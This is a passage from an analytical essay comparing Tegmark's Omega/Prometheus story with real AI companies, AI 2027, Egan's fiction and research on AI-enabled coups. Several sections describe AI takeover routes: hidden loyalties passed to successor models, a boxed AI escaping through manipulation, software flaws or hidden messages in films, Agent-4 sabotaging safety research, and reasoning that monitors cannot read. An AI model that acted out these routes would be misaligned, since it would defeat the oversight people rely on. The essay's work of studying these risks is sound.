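The real companies now take in more money than the Omegas' studio, though. Anthropic takes in $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, compared with the studio's $100 million a day. Prometheus would presumably have been worth even more to paying customers than today's models, so the Omegas could have got rich much more easily by selling access to it. They might have kept a smaller share of the revenue, because running AI for millions of customers is expensive, while a finished film costs almost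 nothing to show again.

The Omegas' best reason to hide is that they want control rather than just money. If they sold access to Prometheus, customers would tell competitors and governments what it could do, and every answer it gave could help somebody train a copy. Selling access would also conflict with keeping Prometheus boxed, because a useful assistant has to deal with complicated requests from strangers, and the Omegas won't allow that.

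But a company can lose a lead by holding its technology back. Google invented the transformer and, by Merchant's account, was years ahead of OpenAI, a smaller company, in language models. It didn't release a chatbot like ChatGPT, partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press after several controversies. When ChatGPT became a success, Google declared an internal emergency and hurried to catch up.

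A team can also stay quiet without building a secret business, if investors trust it enough. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reached a reported value of $32 billion in April 2025 without selling anything. It said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. This is close to what Kokotajlo expected from companies that "go quiet", except that the company's existence and goal were public.

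Developers can also sell one model while keeping a better one for their own research. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. Selling the weaker model brings in revenue without letting competitors study the better one. This is much easier than running a film studio as a front, and a developer that wanted a hidden lead would probably try it first.

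### A story in which the first developer has a competitor

An unfinished story, which its writer posted online for readers to criticise and extend, describes this kind of open competition. An American company called Axim finds a workable design for AGI in October. Bjorn Jenkins, an employee at the European headquarters of a smaller company called BitWise, finds a different one the next March. For more than six months, neither company knows what the other has discovered.

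Axim announces its machine, "Andy", in Times Square at midnight on New Year's Day and begins selling it to American businesses in February. It shows the design only to some officials and safety researchers who promise not to reveal it. Customers pay up to $2 an hour for a worker that thinks almost twice as fast as a person.

By the end of the year, more than five million copies of Andy are working at any time, and Axim's run rate is $68 billion. These figures are consistent, since each copy would have to earn an average of about $1.55 an hour, working around the clock. Axim takes in about $186 million a day, more than the Omegas' studio and close to what OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned in 2026. Only a shortage of computers limits its growth, a problem that real AI companies also ran into.

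Axim is alone in the market for about ten months. BitWise starts selling "Bem" just before Christmas and has 15 million copies by New Year's Eve, although it doesn't run them all at once. Bem has a better short-term memory than Andy but reasons less reliably. Some of Axim's engineers then leave to join BitWise or start their own companies. Parts of the designs leak, but outsiders still don't understand them well enough to build an AGI.

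Axim's early start makes it rich without giving it control over the market. Its announcement also reveals that AGI is possible, which the Omegas keep secret. When Axim adds a better long-term memory and cuts its price to $1.75 an hour, BitWise matches that price the next day.

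## Going public, and what the stories leave out

The Omegas never tell the world about Prometheus. In the version Nautilus printed, people eventually discover who bought some of their news channels, but power passes to the Humanitarian Alliance, which many of them like. A group of companies sets up the Alliance, supposedly to coordinate the community projects they already pay for. It gives people work on those projects instead of cash, and many become more loyal to it than to their own governments. As countries cut taxes, its budget grows far larger than those of all governments combined, and it gradually takes on the role of a world government.

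The public knows roughly as little about the Alliance as Mechanical Turk's customers knew about the workers who transcribed their recordings. The other stories end less smoothly.

### A banker, a billionaire and a president

In "Microcosmic God", the biochemist Kidder is good at turning other people's ideas into working products but has few of his own. So he breeds the Neoterics, tiny beings who live so fast that many generations pass in a short time. They treat his teleprinter messages as divine commands, and he once killed half of them to show his power.

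Kidder's banker, Conant, is the only outsider allowed to contact his island. Conant talks him into providing a new source of energy, then takes over the island and tries to kill him and the workers who built the power plant. Kidder asks the Neoterics for an impenetrable shield. Years later the shield is still up, nobody outside knows whether Kidder is alive, and the narrator dreads the day the Neoterics lower it.

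In "Crystal Nights", an employee leaks details of the billionaire Daniel Cliff's secret, but the leak does him little harm. A few protesters wave placards about enslaved software outside his San Francisco tower. He walks past them, because he has broken no laws and no longer sells anything the public could boycott.

The beings Cliff created, which Egan calls Phites, are a much bigger problem. They start as crab-like creatures in a simulated world, and Cliff lets hundreds of millions of tribes starve to force them to develop language. When he finds they can grieve, he makes them immortal. His computers have no room for more of them, so he also stops them having children, hoping this will drive them to design something better.

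Cliff then gives the Phites a machine for experimenting on real atoms. Within a day, they know about as much particle physics as humans do. That night, they use the machine to create a small universe of their own and disappear into it with his computers, leaving him with burns to 60% of his body.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, involves the government long before the public. OpenBrain, an American company, uses its AIs to speed up its research and hides how capable they have become. Manuel, who reposted the first half on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it the best-researched scenario of its kind he knew.

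| Month in 2027 | OpenBrain's AI | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | 200 employees, 50 US officials and some Chinese spies |
| February | Agent-2 | OpenBrain briefs national security officials, and China steals a copy |
| May | Agent-3 | The President and his advisers have seen an early version |
| July | Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version | Everyone, because OpenBrain announces AGI and releases it |
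| August | Agent-3 | America's closest intelligence allies get limited access |
| September | Agent-4 | Only people inside the project |

OpenBrain briefs the White House early because nobody else can realistically stop the company, and because officials might find out anyway. It goes public when American competitors release AIs nearly as good as the one it had in January. The public therefore finds out roughly six months after the first officials do, and only because OpenBrain has competitors, which the Omegas never face.

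The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the AIs have goals of their own and nobody controls them. In the other, as two of the writers told Lawfare, control goes to a committee of company executives and government officials, including the president. The AI Futures Project has the committee use its power mostly for good and release the AI to the public.

### Why governments don't stop the Omegas

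Tegmark gives some reasons for the weak resistance. The threatened industries all want bailouts, so they compete for the same limited money. Somebody else has taken the right's slogans, and the left is pleased about lower military spending and less poverty. In polls, most people say life is improving. Opponents this divided often lose in real politics too.

However, winning elections takes time. About two years after launch, the Omegas' channels start trying to change opinions. Americans elect only a third of the Senate every two years, so even if Omega-backed candidates won every race, they would need three elections to fill it. The third would fall six to eight years after launch, and the team would have to stay ahead of every competitor until then.

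Countries without free elections would be harder still. Netflix has never been able to run its service in China, and an unknown foreign studio would be unlikely to do better. Tegmark covers hostile dictators in one sentence, saying that they all fall to coups or mass uprisings. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, and about half succeeded. At that rate, the chance of removing five dictators at the first attempt is about 3%. Prometheus would presumably plan better than most generals, but some dictators have nuclear weapons, and a captured plotter could reveal who paid for the plot.

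Governments have also beaten hidden business empires. In 1905, Missouri's attorney general, Herbert Hadley, sued Standard Oil for secretly controlling companies that posed as its competitors, and he won. In a separate case, the US Supreme Court broke up the whole group in 1911. Standard Oil had been dominant for about 30 years by then, so the Omegas could reasonably hope to finish before a court stopped them.

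Governments can act much faster when they want to. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them less than two weeks earlier.

*AI 2027* also assumes that Congress and the courts would be too slow and too poorly informed to intervene. The President's administration does more, putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, wiretapping its employees and considering taking other companies' data centres. But most of this protects OpenBrain from China, and the administration never seriously tries to stop the company from becoming too powerful.

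Real governments paid AI companies a lot of attention in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration revived the idea of government review of powerful models before their release, which its own officials had once mocked. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The next day, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the United States and China had also just agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

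Since August 2, 2026, European regulators have been able to demand documents from companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market, and to test those models. The law mostly exempts models that a company uses only for internal work, but that exemption may not cover a model that makes products for the public, as Prometheus does.

None of this would necessarily uncover Prometheus, since an auditor sees only the systems a company admits to having. But it would make the Omegas' cover stories riskier, because an investigator can demand documents and sworn answers, and lying to one is a crime.

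*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives another reason to worry that governments would act too late. A company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing huge numbers of patents, as the Omegas do, or by shaping regulations while it still has influence. The essay also considers two groups on the same path of economic growth, with one further along.

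If both economies double every ten years, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, but if growth keeps speeding up, the ratio gets larger. Suppose an economy's output is proportional to 1/*y*, where *y* is the number of years left before growth would become infinite. (Something would stop the growth before then.) When the follower has ten years left, a leader one year ahead produces 10/9 (about 1.1) times as much. When the follower has two years left, the leader produces twice as much.

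The Alliance would need growth like this. World output was about $81 trillion in 2017, and governments spent roughly a third of it, or $27 trillion. That is about 740 times the studio's annual revenue of $36.5 billion. To match it, the Omegas would need nearly ten doublings, which would take almost a decade at one doubling a year, or somewhat less if governments kept cutting their budgets.

### Who controls the team

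The Omega tale has no character like Conant. The chief executive gives his team the most powerful machine on Earth, yet nobody quarrels over it, leaves with a copy or tries to take command.

OpenAI's history makes this hard to believe. Several of its senior researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In November 2023, its board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, which he did within five days. The employees won because OpenAI couldn't operate without them, but the Omegas' chief executive wouldn't depend on employees that way once Prometheus was doing nearly all the work.

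Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole countries. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AIs did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

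The study identifies three dangers. A leader could replace human staff with AIs that obey only him. Someone could secretly make an AI loyal to one person while it appears to serve everybody. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

The Omegas already have exclusive access to Prometheus. Whoever wrote the last lines of code before nine o'clock on Friday could also have given it a hidden loyalty to themselves alone. Each version designs the next, so by nightfall that loyalty might have reached version 10, and the other Omegas wouldn't understand the code well enough to find it.

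The obvious precautions would be to require several people to approve important requests, to keep records that nobody can alter, and to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. The Omegas could use the first two, but the third would mean telling outsiders about Prometheus.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical case much like the tale, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system, and some of them gradually start using it for their own ends. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the *AI 2027* team, calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could become an effective dictator. The team also dislikes how much power its own better ending gives to the committee.

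Tegmark raises this danger himself in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*. He supposes that the chief executive had aims like Hitler's or Stalin's all along, hid them until he was powerful enough, and then used Prometheus to run a surveillance state. The magazine version omits this possibility.

A modern team might not need news channels. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that US agencies have had agreements to use ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini since August 2025. Government staff use AI for background research, memos and summaries of bills. An AI with a hidden loyalty could slightly slant thousands of these documents without anyone noticing a pattern. The foundation wants an evaluator outside the executive branch to check that government AI is loyal to the law and not to a particular official.

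### What Prometheus might want

The Omegas worry about Prometheus's goals at the start, so they confine it. By the end, they treat it as a "perfect oracle", though readers of the prelude never learn whether it has goals of its own.

The fourth chapter returns to the question. Leonardo Impett writes in New Left Review that, in Tegmark's view, Prometheus would be "bound to slip its leash sooner or later". Tegmark asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over five except them, and that a group of small children has locked them in a cell and wants their help to make humanity flourish. Most adults would try to get out, even if they loved the children, because explaining everything through the bars would be painfully slow. An AI could reason the same way without hating anyone.

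Tegmark describes several ways Prometheus could escape. It could imitate a grieving team member's dead wife and persuade him to connect a computer he shouldn't. It could exploit a flaw in the software that confines it. It could also hide messages in the material the team releases, to get help from somebody outside. The studio would be ideal for this, since millions of people study popular series frame by frame.

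Prometheus may not need to escape. It writes the growth plan, designs the computer centres, chooses the political candidates and ranks the Alliance's projects, and people all over the world carry out its ideas. The box limits how information leaves the room but doesn't prevent bad advice. If Prometheus's goals differed slightly from the Omegas', it could get much of what it wanted by recommending plans that served both sets of goals.

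Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has no reason to break out of its data centre, because OpenBrain trusts it with more and more work, including the design of its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. The Omegas give Prometheus the same opportunity when they let it design version 2, which it finishes within an hour of launch.

OpenBrain's staff at least get a warning. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety research. Noise normally makes an AI worse, so the result suggests Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that look for particular ideas inside its network also show it thinking about deception when it has no reason to. But none of this is proof, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so the managers hesitate to stop using it.

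They could no longer just read its reasoning, either. Today's language models reason largely by writing text. If a model picks each word or piece of a word from 100,000 possibilities, each pick carries about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). The models in *AI 2027* instead pass long lists of numbers back to themselves. These lists can carry more than 1,000 times as much information, but humans can't understand them.

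Egan had the same idea in 2008. Once the Phites improve their own brains, they invent a language that Cliff's software can't translate. Six months and a dozen extra linguists don't help, so Cliff recruits a Phite named Primo as an informant to explain what the others are doing. Primo is honest as far as anyone can tell, but he doesn't understand everything either.

When Cliff says he needs allies for a coming war among humans, Primo asks whether Cliff has no friends in his own world. Primo also points out that Cliff could have waited until someone built a computer with room for everybody. Cliff answers that he had no choice.

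The two dangers, a takeover by people and a takeover by AI, make each other worse. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who tried to seize power with AI would make it easy for a disloyal AI to seize power from them, because they would have to trust it with a great deal and couldn't easily ask other humans to watch it. The Omegas face the same problem, since keeping the team small protects the secret but leaves fewer people to check the machine.

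### People who don't get a say

The tale contains very little about the people whose lives change. Robots gradually replace most of the workers in manufacturing, transport, warehousing, retail, construction, mining, farming, forestry and fishing. Those industries provided about two-thirds of the world's 3.3 billion jobs in 2017, so more than a billion people would have to find other work.

The Omegas' companies hire many of these workers for community projects, but the workers would then depend on an employer whose owners they couldn't name. Nobody elects the Alliance, so if the Omegas changed their minds about schools or hospitals, voters couldn't remove them, and governments would no longer have the money to take over those services. Democracy is the first of the seven slogans, but its hidden purpose is to give the empire more influence over who wins elections.

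Others lose their savings. Most of the new companies don't sell shares to the public, so pension funds own the old companies, whose value keeps falling. Investment firms also find that somebody always outsmarts their trading programs, which suggests that the Omegas have gone back to trading. Prometheus also advises on which politicians to bribe, but the story covers this crime more briefly than it covers the lip movements of cartoon characters.

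*AI 2027* gives the public more of a role. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and by the following July 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. This opposition has little effect on the company, but the government has to respond with job training and unemployment insurance.

Tegmark thinks the Omegas can avoid such anger quite cheaply. He writes that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus, so the companies could win these people over with "a modest fraction" of their profits.

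In 2017, 4% of world income was about $3.2 trillion, or roughly $860 a year for each of 3.75 billion people. Doubling their income would cost another $3.2 trillion a year, about 90 times the studio's revenue. If the studio gave away all its revenue, each person would get less than $10 a year, a rise of about 1%.

The rest of the Omegas' empire could eventually contribute far more. But if $3.2 trillion were a tenth of the empire's annual profits, it would be making $32 trillion a year. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that all the world's corporations made about $11.5 trillion in profit in 2015.

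The 4% figure depends on how one measures income. The World Inequality Lab put the poorest half's share at around 9%, after allowing for lower prices in poor countries. The share is smaller at ordinary exchange rates, which the Omegas would use to pay people, so Tegmark's figure may be about right for his purpose.

People might change how they vote even if their income doesn't double. The economists Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito studied a monthly cash payment to poor households in Uruguay, comparing those just below the income cut-off with those just above it. Households that got the money were over ten percentage points more likely to prefer the government that introduced it to the previous one. Raising the income of the world's poorest half by 10% would cost $320 billion a year, nearly nine times the studio's revenue.

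A world average is a poor guide to elections, though, because people vote in their own countries. Most of the world's poorest half live in Asia and Africa, and paying them wins no votes in American elections. The poorest half of American adults, about 117 million people, had an average income of roughly $16,200 before taxes and benefits in 2014, according to Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Raising just those Americans' incomes by 10% would cost about $190 billion a year, five times what the studio takes in.

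Services could be much better value than cash. The Omegas' free courses, for example, range from basic reading to cancer immunotherapy for researchers, and once Prometheus has made a course, teaching another student costs almost nothing. If each person in the poorest half valued such services at a few hundred dollars a year, the Omegas could win a lot of gratitude for far less than $3.2 trillion. But clinics, housing and care for the elderly would still need staff and buildings.

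### Impett's political criticism

Impett objects to the politics of the whole book. He complains that it contains more about the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, and even less about AI's role in global capitalism. He also sees the AI safety movement as largely a project of science popularisers and "wealthy industrialists", rather than one that grew up among worried engineers.

He has a point about the industrialists. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, and he later started an AI company of his own. The tale also takes a convenient view of business, in which ordinary companies are greedy and beg for bailouts while the Omegas' companies build schools. Almost nobody asks who should own the AI that makes this possible.

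Impett's technical criticism has held up less well. He wrote that many researchers would doubt whether a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Language models have since learned a surprising amount from text, although robots still struggle with jobs that people learn by touch.

Tegmark could reply that he wrote the story to make readers ask political questions, and he does ask in his closing note whether they would want this future. The story also addresses capitalism, since it is about a private company taking over the world. But readers have to be quite alert to object to their methods, because nearly everyone the Omegas harm is a dictator, a tycoon or a failing television executive.
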